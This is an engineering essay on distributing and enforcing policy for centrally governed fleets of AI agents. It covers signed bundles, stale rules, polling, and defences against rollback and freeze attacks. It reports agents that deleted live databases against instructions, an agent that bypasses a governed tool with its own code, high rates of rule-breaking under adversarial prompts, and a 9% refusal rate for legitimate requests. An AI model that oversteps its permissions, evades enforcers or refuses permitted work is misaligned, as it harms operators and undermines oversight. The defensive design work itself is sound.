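# Separating Policy Distribution from Enforcement in Centrally Governed Fleets of AI Agents

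## Background: a central authority, local enforcers and the rules between them

An organisation that runs many AI agents needs some way to control what they do. In one common design, a central authority writes the rules, signs them and sends them out, and software close to each agent checks every action against the latest copy it has received. The agents can then keep working when the authority is slow or unreachable, but they may act for a while under rules that it has already replaced.

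Engineers worked out the main parts of this design around 2000, for network routers and company software. The design is harder to apply to AI agents, because nobody fixes in advance which actions they will take or in what order.

### Agents, tool calls and fleets

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out step by step, with a language model choosing each step as it goes. An agent asked for a quarterly report might read a customer database, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result. The same agent may take different steps on another run of the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

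Whenever an agent acts on something outside the model, it makes a tool call. The call names a tool, such as "send email" or "run database query", and supplies details such as the recipient or the text of the query. The model only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into an action. A natural place to check the call is after the model writes it and before the software carries it out.

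A fleet is all the agents that one authority governs. The running example is an invented fleet of 2,000 agents, each making one tool call every two seconds, which comes to 1,000 calls a second for the fleet, or 3.6 million an hour. Some of these agents maintain customer records, and the rules allow them to write to the production database, the live one the business runs on. At noon, the authority withdraws that permission. The practical test of the design is how long the last agent can still write and what it does in the meantime.

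### One tool call, from rule to action

The authority is the party entitled to write and sign the rules. On the morning before the withdrawal, it decides that record-keeping agents may change up to 100 rows of the production database at a time, and that larger changes need a person's approval. Machine-readable rules like these make up the policy. The authority puts them into a versioned, signed package called a policy bundle, in this case version 41. A distributor, which may be just a file server, delivers version 41 to every machine that runs agents.

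Suppose an agent makes a call that would update 12 rows in a database. The enforcer, the software that can allow or block a call, intercepts it before it reaches the database. The enforcer sends the details to the decision point, the software that evaluates calls against the policy, which often runs on the same machine. The decision point looks up the agent's role, finds the matching rule and returns "allow", and the enforcer lets the call through. If the agent had tried to change 12,000 rows, the decision point would have returned "send for approval".

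Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a product with the same three outcomes: allow, deny or require approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes control over actions from older control over access by the option to require approval. An agent may be allowed to use a database and still need a person's approval for a particular change to it.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists four places to put an enforcer: a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own code, a gateway between the agents and the servers that provide their tools, a web proxy on the network path (for agents whose code the operator does not control), and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an enforcer near the model has more information about the task and the purpose of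 a call than one near the resource, but it is easier to bypass. The paper recommends layers of both.

Bypassing is a practical concern because an enforcer cannot control a call that never reaches it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the governed email tool. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design that does not yet have measured results, would block this route by having the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. An agent that tries to reach the database directly would be unable to connect.

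### Where the roles come from

*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) separates deciding from enforcing in computer networks, where the decision is whether a given user may reserve bandwidth on a router. The "policy enforcement point" always runs on the router. The "policy decision point" can run on the router or on a remote server, or a local decision point can give a partial answer and a remote one make the final decision. The paper warns against expecting every router to consult a remote decision point, because the delays could be long, and calls for designs that can recover when a network failure disconnects the two points.

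XACML, a standard language for access rules first released in February 2003, applied the same division to company software. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by the standards body OASIS, explains the motive. Large enterprises configured each mail system and each remote-access system separately, so changing a policy was expensive and unreliable, and getting a single view of the safeguards in force was close to impossible. An organisation with 2,000 separately configured agents would face the same problems.

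XACML has a name for most of the parts in the example:

| Part | Name in XACML | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's rule-writing system | Policy administration point | Creates the rule on database writes |
| Distributor | None | Carries version 41 to each machine |
| Decision point | Policy decision point | Evaluates the 12-row update |
| Enforcer | Policy enforcement point | Releases or blocks the update |
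| Source of facts | Policy information point | Supplies the agent's role |

In XACML, the enforcement point receives a request and passes it on for translation into a common format. The decision point requests any missing facts, evaluates the policy and returns one of four answers: "permit", "deny", "not applicable" if no policy covers the request, or "indeterminate" if an error occurred during evaluation. The policy may attach duties, called obligations, to an answer. The enforcement point must refuse access if it cannot interpret and carry out all of them.

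The table has an empty cell because OASIS notes that policies may travel in any number of ways and prescribes none. The draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the same roles and leaves the same gap. This gap hardly matters with one decision point near the authority, but when each of 2,000 agents has a decision point beside it, much of the difficulty is in delivering the policies.

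Recent agent systems still separate central authority from local enforcement. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps rules and records centrally and puts one shared check in front of every action, whichever agent or framework it comes from. New rules took effect without any change to the agents, their prompts or their models. On 1,220 cases from a public benchmark, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of safe ones, so an enforcer placed in front of every action can still receive a wrong decision.

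### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an enforcer

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task. Kaptein and colleagues write that telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to do so, but that no mechanism stops the email if the model produces the tool call anyway. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this practice "Pretty Please" policy enforcement.

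Instructions in prompts have publicly failed to stop agents from deleting data. Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, against explicit instructions, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, described a similar loss at the software company PocketOS, whose agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Baracaldo attributes one such deletion to relying on a prompt when ordinary access control was available and would have been the right tool.

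Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, measured how well an agent follows a policy placed in its prompt. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to get it to break a rule with a tool it was allowed to use, such as making a transfer above a set limit. The agent made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13 to 15% with it. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

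Prompts are less effective when the model lacks the facts a rule depends on. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the prompt contained general company rules but no details about the people and records involved. Violations fell from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases.

These rates come from cases built to provoke violations, so they don't show how often an agent breaks a rule in ordinary work, and better models will probably lower them. Even a very low rate would be a problem, because the authority needs every write to the production database to fail from noon on, and a prompt can only make the attempts rarer.

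Decisions made outside the agent can be wrong too. Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge the agent's calls, and it still let a violation through in about 8% of the hostile episodes. A rule as simple as "no writes to the production database" does not need a model, because ordinary code can compare the call's target with a list. Baracaldo recommends this kind of fixed check wherever a rule is precise enough, and does not object to also describing the rule in the prompt as guidance. An agent with up-to-date instructions may waste less time on calls that the enforcer will refuse.

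### What a hash, a signature and an expiry date prove

A machine that receives a policy bundle over a network needs some assurance that the bundle is genuine.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An enforcer that has the correct hash of version 41 from a trusted source can confirm that its copy is exact. However, the hash does not identify who wrote the file, and someone who replaces the bundle in transit can compute a new hash for the replacement.

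The authority keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key but only a holder of the secret key can make. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the authority's secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the rule is still current. The signature on version 41 remains valid after noon, when the authority no longer wants anyone to use that version.

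An expiry date in the signed text gives the last moment at which anyone may rely on that text. Because the signature covers the date, nobody without the key can extend it. Racioppi includes a validity period in every signed authorisation, along with the agent's identity and the tools it may use. Once the date has passed, any machine with a correct clock can tell that the permission has expired. Before then, the date shows only how long the authority, when it signed, was willing to let the rule run.

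Suppose the authority signs version 41 of a policy at 8:00 a.m., with expiry at midnight, and then changes the rule at noon. At 12:05, on a machine that missed the change, version 41 still passes every check because its hash matches, its signature is valid and it has almost twelve hours left, but its rule is now wrong. This is a stale policy, one that an enforcer still applies after the authority has replaced or withdrawn it.

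Shaw found the same limit with records of past decisions. The records formed a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it. Shaw set the database to confirm new entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it in five separate runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, but every chain still passed verification because a chain that has lost its newest entries is still a valid, shorter chain. Similarly, an enforcer that holds versions 1 to 41 cannot detect from them that version 42 exists. It needs a recent message from the authority, which it cannot get during a network failure.

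### Local copies against central answers

Sending every request to a single central decision point solves this problem, because a withdrawal at noon then applies to the next request from any agent. But every request then waits for a trip across the network, and the centre has to make 1,000 decisions a second. The product that Shaw tested sustained a median of 58.5 a second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The example fleet needs about 17 times that rate. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, and the product saved a durable record before each answer, so the result is not an upper limit for central services, but it does show why their throughput should be measured.

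Money and hardware help less with an outage. If the central decision point is unreachable for ten minutes, the fleet attempts 600,000 unevaluated calls. The enforcers can fail closed, refusing those calls and stopping all work that depends on tools, or fail open, letting the calls through with no rules applied for ten minutes. The product in Shaw's tests fails open by default and keeps a local log of each call that ran without a decision. Its documentation recommends failing closed for every role whose rules are binding.

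A local decision point with its own copy of the policy bundle avoids most of these problems. It checks calls without a network request and adds little delay. During an outage, the agents keep following the last rules they received.

That strength becomes a problem at noon, when the authority signs version 42, which removes the permission to write. Most machines receive it soon afterwards, but one has no link to the distributor from 11:58 to 12:20, though it can still reach the database. Until the link returns, its enforcer correctly applies version 41 and so allows writes that the authority has forbidden. A single agent on that machine can make 600 tool calls between noon and 12:20. The number that are database writes depends on the agent's work that day, but even one bad write may cause harm.

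No design can let a cut-off enforcer keep working and also give it information about changes made since it lost contact. Racioppi's design compromises by letting the enforcer use its local information about withdrawals until that information reaches a set age, after which it refuses requests. This limits how long a withdrawn permission can survive, but a long enough interruption will still stop the agents. Someone has to choose the age limit, and the right one for reading a public web page is unlikely to suit writing to a production database.

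## Choosing which decisions are made centrally and which locally

An operator can check tool calls in three ways. Central checking sends every call to a central service for a decision. Local checking evaluates every call near the agent against a cached copy of the policy. Split checking decides routine calls locally and sends only high-impact ones to the centre. The table compares these designs for the example fleet. It assumes that each agent's decision point polls for a newer policy once a minute and that 1% of calls are high-impact.

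| | Central checking | Local checking | Split checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per call | Network trip, queueing and evaluation | Evaluation only | Evaluation only for 99% of calls |
| Requests to the centre | 1,000 a second | 33 a second | 43 a second |
| Ten-minute outage | 600,000 calls get no decision | All calls continue under the last policy received | 6,000 calls get no decision, 594,000 continue |
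| Time for a rule change to take effect, with the centre reachable | Next call | Up to a minute | Next call if high-impact, otherwise up to a minute |

### How often to poll

Under local checking, the load on the centre depends on how often the decision points poll, not on how many tool calls the agents make. If N agents each poll every T seconds, the centre receives N/T requests a second. For 2,000 agents, that is 33 a second with polling every minute and 0.56 with polling every hour. However, polling less often means agents can follow outdated rules for longer. After a rule changes, an agent can make up to 30 calls under the old rule if it polls every minute, and up to 1,800 if it polls every hour.

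Polling every two seconds brings the load back to 1,000 requests a second, the same as central checking, because each agent makes one call every two seconds. These requests take less work to answer, since usually nothing has changed, and the agents do not wait for them. But a withdrawn permission can still remain in effect for two seconds. An operator who wants a shorter gap would send fewer requests by checking every call centrally. For agents that make fewer calls, central checking sends fewer requests even at much longer polling intervals. An agent that makes one call every ten minutes would poll 300 times per call at a two-second interval. If the fleet ran on 100 machines with 20 agents each, and the agents on each machine shared a decision point that polled every two seconds, the load would be only 50 requests a second.

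At the other extreme, an operator could check an agent's authority only once, when the agent joins the system. For agents that handle data shared between organisations, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, prefer evaluating the policy at every action, because ending the underlying agreement then ends the agent's authority, provided that each evaluation includes checking that the agreement still stands.

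### How much delay a central check adds

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) timed a local check on one workstation with 256 policies loaded. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. One worker process handled 7,800 actions a minute, which would be enough for 260 of the example agents.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* reports longer delays for a service that evaluates each request with two separate policy engines and saves a record before it answers. Median delays ranged from 39.5 milliseconds for a wrapper in the agent's code to 91.8 milliseconds for a tool gateway. Everything ran on one laptop, so none of that delay came from distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a centre 6,000 kilometres away would add at least 60 milliseconds for the round trip. Even the slowest arrangement would then take about 150 milliseconds,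 less than 8% of the two seconds between an agent's calls.

Queueing can be worse than distance. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, use a standard formula for the average wait W at a single server when requests arrive at random:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = λE[S]

Here λ is the number of requests a second, S is the time to serve one, E[ ] means the average, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. If the example fleet sends 1,000 requests a second to a server that takes exactly 0.9 milliseconds for each, the server is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about 4 milliseconds. If each request takes 0.99 milliseconds instead, the average wait rises to 49 milliseconds. A central service therefore needs spare capacity. Because the formula contains the square of S, a few slow decisions can also delay many quick ones.

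With that capacity in place, delay is a weak argument against central checking for agents that act every two seconds, and the outage is a stronger one.

### Which decisions need the centre

Sharma and Shah propose that software near the agents use cached policy to decide whether to allow low-risk actions, and consult a regional or global authority about actions that are high-impact, are ambiguous, or cross from one organisation's control into another's. A frequently repeated low-risk action can reuse an earlier approval until that approval expires or the policy changes. The local software must not treat a failure to reach the centre as permission.

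Sharma and Shah also argue that different kinds of information need different levels of consistency, meaning how closely each copy must match the latest version. A tool's description and response-time figures can be out of date without much harm, but news that the authority has withdrawn a permission may need to arrive much sooner. A grant of authority falls in between, because a short lifetime limits how long an old copy remains usable. Handling all of these the same way would make the system either needlessly slow or unsafe. The proposal is an architecture without measurements, and they leave the right level of consistency for each kind of information as a research question.

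Some decisions must be made centrally even if the rules never change. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two. Suppose the example fleet has a spending limit of $10,000 a day. No local decision point has a record of what the other 1,999 agents have spent. The operator could give each agent a fixed share of $5, which is safe to check locally but rules out any larger payment, or keep the running total in one place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division between local and central enforcement. A sidecar, a small proxy that runs beside each agent, limits what that agent may do and removes personal data, while a central gateway enforces budgets that span several agents.

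*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies split checking to agents that edit engineering designs and run simulations. Central services manage the policy and its versions. Gates close to the agents and tools enforce it, in line with guidance for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. When the central service is down, high-risk writes fail closed. Low-risk reads can continue with logging alone, but the results cannot be used as formal evidence. A disconnected machine can work from a policy bundle with an expiry date, but any action that depends on the current approved design has to wait.

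Their prototype shows why that last group has to wait. The central store accepted an agent's change only if the approved design had not changed since the system checked the agent's change against it. In 16,481 test cases the design had changed in the meantime, and the store refused all of them. An up-to-date copy of the rules would not have been enough to catch these cases, because that required knowing that someone else had just changed the design.

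The prototype's timings also suggest that updating shared records slows a central service more than the checks do. The checks alone took between 0.4 and 61 microseconds at the median. The full services, which also wrote to a shared database, peaked at 518 operations a second with eight clients and fell to between 270 and 300 with 32 or more. At the higher loads, clients competed to update the same records, and an average operation took 13 to 15 attempts. With 64 clients, the slowest 1% of operations took at least 3.2 seconds.

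When the database saved each change to disk before confirming it, the slowest 1% of operations took at least 4.4 seconds. The test ran on one computer, and an "operation" here involves more than a policy decision, so 518 a second is not an upper limit for central checking. Still, evaluating a rule took very little time, while keeping shared records consistent was slow. An operator therefore gains most by handling calls locally when they need no shared record.

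### Where the enforcer sits

Where the enforcer intercepts a call is a separate choice from where the policy is evaluated. A gateway, for instance, can evaluate the policy itself or query a central service. The enforcer's position determines which facts are available for the decision and who can change or remove the check.

**A wrapper around each tool in the agent's software** has the call's full arguments and the tool's definition. In the tests in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, it added the least delay but had no information about the network address the call would reach. The team that builds the agent usually administers the wrapper, so 2,000 agents from many teams may have many versions of it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) rates the coverage of such wrappers as "best-effort" because it depends on how each agent is built.

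Enforcement in the operating system lets the team that runs the machines stop a process from opening a file or a network connection, even when the process is running code the agent has just written. But the operating system works at the level of files, processes and connections, so it can block all access to the database server but cannot tell an update of 12 rows from one of 12,000. Sharma and Shah describe how hard it is to turn a permission such as "read project logs" into exact paths and credentials. If the translation is too broad, the agent gets more access than anyone intended, and if it is too narrow, the agent cannot do its work. Wei and Xiong consider a personal device both the most exposed place for an enforcer, because it holds the user's private data, and the strongest, because its hardware can be used to verify the software running on it.

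**At a tool gateway**, a central platform or security team can administer one set of rules for agents built in different ways. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a commercial example. The customer attaches a policy engine to a gateway, and its rules can depend on the user's identity, the tool and the details of the call. The rules can also depend on earlier events in the same session, for example by forbidding a transfer unless an approval came first, or by keeping a running total under a budget. That total covers only one session, so it would not enforce the fleet's $10,000 limit.

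AgentCore's guarantee applies only to traffic that goes through the gateway. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, any gateway misses the model's reasoning, its reads from memory, and actions inside a sandbox where the agent runs code. An ordinary network proxy misses more. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that Envoy, a common proxy for cloud services, routes requests by their headers and does not interpret the tool call inside. Newer proxies made for agents do interpret tool calls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that because these proxies run outside the agent, the same one can serve agents with different models and frameworks.

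A gateway can also lack a fact that a rule needs. In the system that *One Policy, Four Interception Points* tested, an operator could write a list of permitted network destinations and deploy it behind a gateway that had no settings for identifying destinations. The decision point marked the rule "not applicable" and allowed the call. The record showed this, but the operator had no control over destinations. When the enforcers supplied the same facts, their outcomes were identical in all 1,865 comparisons, so the main thing to check before choosing an enforcement point is whether the facts for each rule are available there.

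**At the service acted on.** A database or payment service holds the actual records and balances, so every request for them reaches it, including requests that bypass the gateway. The service's owner administers the check. The service usually doesn't know the purpose of the call or the limits that came with the task. In Wei and Xiong's example of how this information is lost, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, the agent receives a credential that lets it send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Services run by other companies may not check even that. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 tool servers reachable over the internet, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication.

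*guardscope* (2026) predicts that none of eight control designs would check every kind of action an agent can take. The operator of the example fleet would therefore combine several enforcers. The operating system blocks direct connections from agents to the database, the gateway applies the 100-row rule, and the gateway's database account has no permission to delete tables.

### Sorting actions by risk

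The operator still has to decide which calls count as high-impact. This depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action, how much it puts at risk, and how long it can wait. An action can stay local if it is reversible and any damage an outdated policy could allow is tolerable. Otherwise it should go to the centre, unless waiting is likely to do more harm than a wrong decision, in which case the operator can allow it locally up to a fixed limit.

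An agent can do at most v × r × A of damage under a withdrawn rule, where v is the damage from one wrong call, r is the number of calls the agent makes per second, and A is the maximum age of its policy in seconds. Suppose the decision points poll every minute and stop using a policy once it is more than two minutes old, which allows for one failed poll. An agent that makes one call every two seconds can then make 60 calls under the old rule. If each call updates 12 rows, an administrator can restore the 720 affected rows, but if each call makes a $5,000 payment, the $300,000 may be unrecoverable.

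Calls sent to the centre should rarely go to a person. If human reviewers checked 1% of the fleet's calls and took a minute over each, 600 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Checking one call in 100,000 would mean 36 reviews an hour, which one person could handle. Lee and Lee similarly found that if people in a central pool approved data-sharing rules drafted by agents, the pool would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants. In Racioppi's design, the call waits while the reviewer sees it next to the clause that triggered the review. Seeing the two together should at least make each decision quicker.

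For five actions of the example fleet, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Reversibility and value | Tolerance of delay | Where to decide | If the centre is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Changes nothing, low value | Seconds | Locally | Continue under the last policy |
| Update 12 customer records | Reversible, moderate value | Seconds | Locally | Refuse once the policy is two minutes old |
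| Freeze an account after signs of fraud | Reversible, costly if late | Almost none | Locally, up to ten accounts an hour per agent | Continue within the limit |
| Email a report to an outside address | Irreversible, value depends on the contents | Minutes | Centrally | Wait |
| Pay a supplier $5,000 | Often irreversible, high value | Hours | Centrally, against the fleet's running total | Wait |

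Under these settings, the machine that lost its link at 11:58 would stop updating customer records by noon, whereas the cached policy alone would have let it continue until 12:20. It would stop even if the authority had changed nothing that day, and the records would go without updates for twenty minutes.

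## Signing and publishing a policy

Rules like these reach the enforcers in a policy bundle, so anyone who can substitute a different bundle can change them. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026) proposes a fix for this vulnerability in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks agents' actions against policy. The toolkit loads any policy file it can parse, so an attacker who can write to the right folder or tamper with a download can silently change the rules for every agent in a deployment.

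The proposal dates from 29 May 2026. In June, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the toolkit's index of design decisions, still listed it as "proposed". The label "accepted" is used only for designs already in the software. Version 5.0 of the toolkit adds a new policy layer, the *Agent Control Specification*, which is in public preview, so details of the proposal may change before anyone uses it.

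### Making a bundle

Suppose the authority publishes version 41, whose rules are in a few text files. The publishing software hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, a short file that also contains the publisher's identity, the bundle's name, version number and creation date, and the hash of any other bundle it depends on. The manifest's hash identifies the whole bundle, because any change to a rule changes the manifest.

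The authority signs the manifest with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The manifest has no expiry date. Instead, each deployment's operator sets a maximum age for bundles, which is 365 days by default.

Next, the authority adds the bundle's hash to a transparency log, an append-only list in which outsiders can detect altered or deleted entries. The log returns a signed summary of its current contents and an inclusion proof, a short series of hashes that links the bundle to the summary. The log must reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version number but different contents, so someone who steals the authority's signing key cannot pass off a malicious bundle as version 41.

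Finally, each deployment installs the bundle. The installer writes a lockfile, which records the hash of every bundle in use, the key that signed the bundle, and the proof from the log. The machines load only what the lockfile lists. When the authority signs a new version, nothing changes on a machine until that machine receives a new lockfile.

### Checks before loading

Each deployment also has a trust file that lists the publishers whose bundles it accepts. The list starts empty. For each publisher, the operator adds the fingerprints of its public keys (called pinning the keys), a minimum version number and the kinds of rules the publisher may write. In Microsoft's example, a company's own policy team may write refusals and spending limits but not rules about outbound network traffic. A community publisher may write only permissions and content filters.

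The loader, the software that reads a bundle into the decision point, goes through 17 steps. In condensed form, it does the following:

1. It scans the archive in memory and rejects it if it exceeds 10 MiB or if its files do not match the manifest.
2. It looks up the publisher in the trust file, and stops if the publisher is missing or the operator has blocked this bundle or its signing key.
3. It verifies the signature, which must come from a pinned key, and the hash of every file.
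4. It parses the rules to find out what kinds they are, and compares them with what this publisher may write.
5. It checks that the version number is not below the minimum and that the bundle is not too old.
6. It verifies the log's proof and looks for a later log entry that revokes the bundle.
7. It compares the bundle's hash with the lockfile.
8. It runs the same checks on every bundle that this one depends on, combines the rules and writes an audit record.

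The manifest includes the author's description of the kinds of rules in the bundle, but the loader does not rely on it. If it did, a publisher could describe a bundle as content filters but include a permission to make payments. By default, the loader also rejects any policy section it cannot classify.

If any check fails, the loader rejects the whole bundle and never loads part of a policy or continues with a warning. The toolkit already refuses actions when it cannot evaluate a policy, so a mistake in the lockfile could stop an agent the next time it restarts. Microsoft proposes running the same checks when developers build the software, which would catch most such mistakes before deployment.

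To withdraw a bundle, the publisher adds a signed revocation entry to the log. The entry contains the bundle's hash and one of four reasons: a compromised key, a compromised build, an error in the policy, or deprecation. The signature must come from a key that is still trusted or from a recovery key that the operator pinned in advance. Nobody can delete a revocation entry, so a publisher who revokes a bundle by mistake has to release a new version. An operator can also block a bundle or a key in its own trust file without waiting for the publisher.

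The authority should deliver the lockfile for version 42 of a policy to each machine before revoking version 41, unless version 41 is so dangerous that stopping the agents is better. If it revokes version 41 first, a machine that does not yet have the new lockfile may restart with no policy that it can load.

### When two bundles disagree

A deployment may load bundles from several publishers. Under Microsoft's rule, the loader combines the refusals from every bundle and applies them before any permission. No bundle can remove, narrow or outrank a refusal in another bundle.

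Suppose the database team's bundle allows record-keeping agents to read customer records and update up to 100 rows at a time, while the security team's bundle refuses all writes to the production database. A record-keeping agent can read a record because one bundle allows it and neither refuses it. If the agent tries to update 12 rows, the request is refused, regardless of which bundle loaded first or what priority the database team gave its rule.

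If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of calls that the two bundles allow, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets they refuse, the agents may make the calls in

(P₁ ∪ P₂) \ (R₁ ∪ R₂)

that is, every call that at least one bundle allows and neither refuses. A third bundle can add to either union, but it cannot take anything out of R₁ ∪ R₂.

This makes the noon withdrawal simpler, since the security team can add a refusal without editing the database team's bundle. Restoring the permission is harder, because either the security team must publish a version of its bundle without the refusal or the operator must remove that bundle from the lockfile. The rule therefore protects refusals against other bundles, but not against a person who controls the lockfile.

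It also means that one careless refusal can stop the fleet. If any bundle refuses all database access, no other bundle can make an exception. That is a good reason not to let community publishers write refusals. Their refusals could not weaken the company's own, but they could halt its agents.

### Attacks with genuine files

An attacker who controls the file server but has none of the authority's keys can still do harm by choosing which genuine files to send. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, addresses this problem. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

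The Update Framework's *Security* lists the known attacks. In a rollback attack, the server sends a version older than the one the machine already has, such as version 40, which might lack the 100-row limit. In an indefinite freeze attack, the server keeps sending version 41 after noon. The machine gets a normal reply every time it polls, with no sign that version 42 exists.

A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current together. Suppose one file lets agents pay trusted suppliers without approval, and another lists the trusted suppliers. If the authority loosens the payment rule and shortens the list on the same day, an attacker could send the new rule with the old list. If the authority signed each file separately, both signatures would be valid.

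The list also includes endless downloads that fill a machine's disk, and fast-forward attacks, which use the rollback defence to block genuine updates. An attacker who briefly gains the ability to publish sets the version number extremely high, so every later genuine version looks old.

### Separate keys and a short-lived timestamp

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. For the example fleet, they would work like this:

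| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each policy bundle | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online, signing automatically |

Each role can require signatures from a minimum number of keyholders, such as three out of five, so that a thief with only one key cannot produce a validly signed file. Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date.

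When an enforcer polls at 12:01, it first looks for a new root file. The new file must have a version number exactly one higher than the old file's and enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. An enforcer that has been off for a year can follow the key changes one at a time to the current set.

The enforcer then downloads the timestamp file, which is small because every machine fetches it often. If the file's version number is the one the enforcer already has, there is nothing new. If the number is higher, the enforcer uses the hash in the file to check the new snapshot. The snapshot contains the version number of the current targets file, which contains the hash of version 42. At each stage the enforcer checks the signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that no version number has gone down.

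Rollback fails because the enforcer records the version numbers it has seen. The same check applies to the authority, so to return to version 40's rules, it would have to publish them as version 43. Mixing files from different versions fails because one snapshot fixes the version of every file.

A freeze can last only until the timestamp expires. If the timestamp service signs a new file every minute and each file is valid for two minutes, an attacker can replay the last file that leads to version 41 only until about 12:02. After that, the enforcer can detect that it may be missing an update, but it cannot distinguish an attack from an outage.

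The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp and the snapshot are separate files with separate keys. The timestamp key has to be online, where it is easier to steal. A thief could not use it to write a new policy, or to restore an old one on a machine that has already received a newer one. But the thief could keep signing fresh timestamps for the old snapshot until that snapshot or its targets file expired. *Roles and metadata* calls the risk from a stolen timestamp key minimal. That seems right for software updates, but in an agent fleet, delaying a policy update could leave a withdrawn permission in force, so the files signed with offline keys should not have expiry dates years away.

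TUF also leaves the application to handle an expired timestamp. The update stops with an error, but the policy already on the machine stays in use. The operator has to add a rule that makes permissions lapse when the timestamp expires.

Uptane, an update standard for road vehicles, uses the same four roles, so engineers have already adapted the scheme to fleets of machines.

### How Microsoft's proposal compares

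Microsoft's design deals well with some of these attacks and barely addresses others:

| Attack | Defence in TUF | Defence in Microsoft's design |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old version | The machine remembers the versions it has seen | The lockfile requires one exact bundle, and the trust file sets a minimum version |
| Withholding a new version | The timestamp soon expires | The log may show a revocation, and bundles expire after 365 days |
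| Mixing versions | One snapshot covers all files | The manifest covers all files in a bundle, and the lockfile covers all bundles |
| Endless download | Signed file sizes and download limits | A 10 MiB limit |
| One stolen signing key | Several keys must sign | One pinned key is enough, but the machine still needs a new lockfile |

The protection against mixing is strong, but the protection against replay is harder to judge. A malicious file server cannot get a machine to load version 40, because its hash does not match the one in the lockfile. But the loader does not record the highest version it has loaded, so an attacker who can restore an old lockfile can bring back an old bundle. An attacker who can restore an old trust file can also lower the minimum version. Microsoft relies on the deployment platform to protect the trust file and leaves signing it to later work.

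The weakest point is withholding. Suppose the machine that loses its link at 11:58 stays offline this time. Its lockfile contains the log's summary and inclusion proof from that morning, so if the machine restarts in the afternoon, the loader can confirm offline that version 41 was in the log. It cannot detect that the authority revoked version 41 at noon, because the saved summary predates the revocation. The lockfile check also passes, because the lockfile still requires version 41.

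The log and the lockfile therefore prove that the cut-off machine has the genuine bundle its operator chose, but not that the bundle is still current. The only remaining limit is the maximum age, and one agent could make about 15.8 million calls in 365 days. The loader checks this limit only when it runs, so an enforcer that never restarts would keep using a bundle past its maximum age unless the operator also schedules the regular re-checks that Microsoft recommends.

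Even a connected machine could miss a revocation until someone refreshes its lockfile, because Microsoft would have routine loads use the saved proof too, to avoid a log lookup at every start. The trust file has no setting for the saved summary's maximum age.

Lowering the maximum age would help only a little. It is set in days, and an agent can make 43,200 calls in one day. The authority would also have to issue a new version every day, even if no rule had changed, because a new creation date changes the manifest's hash and the log does not accept a new hash under an old version number. Every machine would then need a new lockfile for each version, and the authority would have to use the policy key daily when it ought to be offline.

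A separate timestamp avoids these problems because the authority can renew it every minute without changing the bundle. Microsoft could add one, or could require a recent summary from the log. With the summary, the machine would also have to read the new entries or trust the log's operator to report them, because an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but cannot show that the log contains no revocation.

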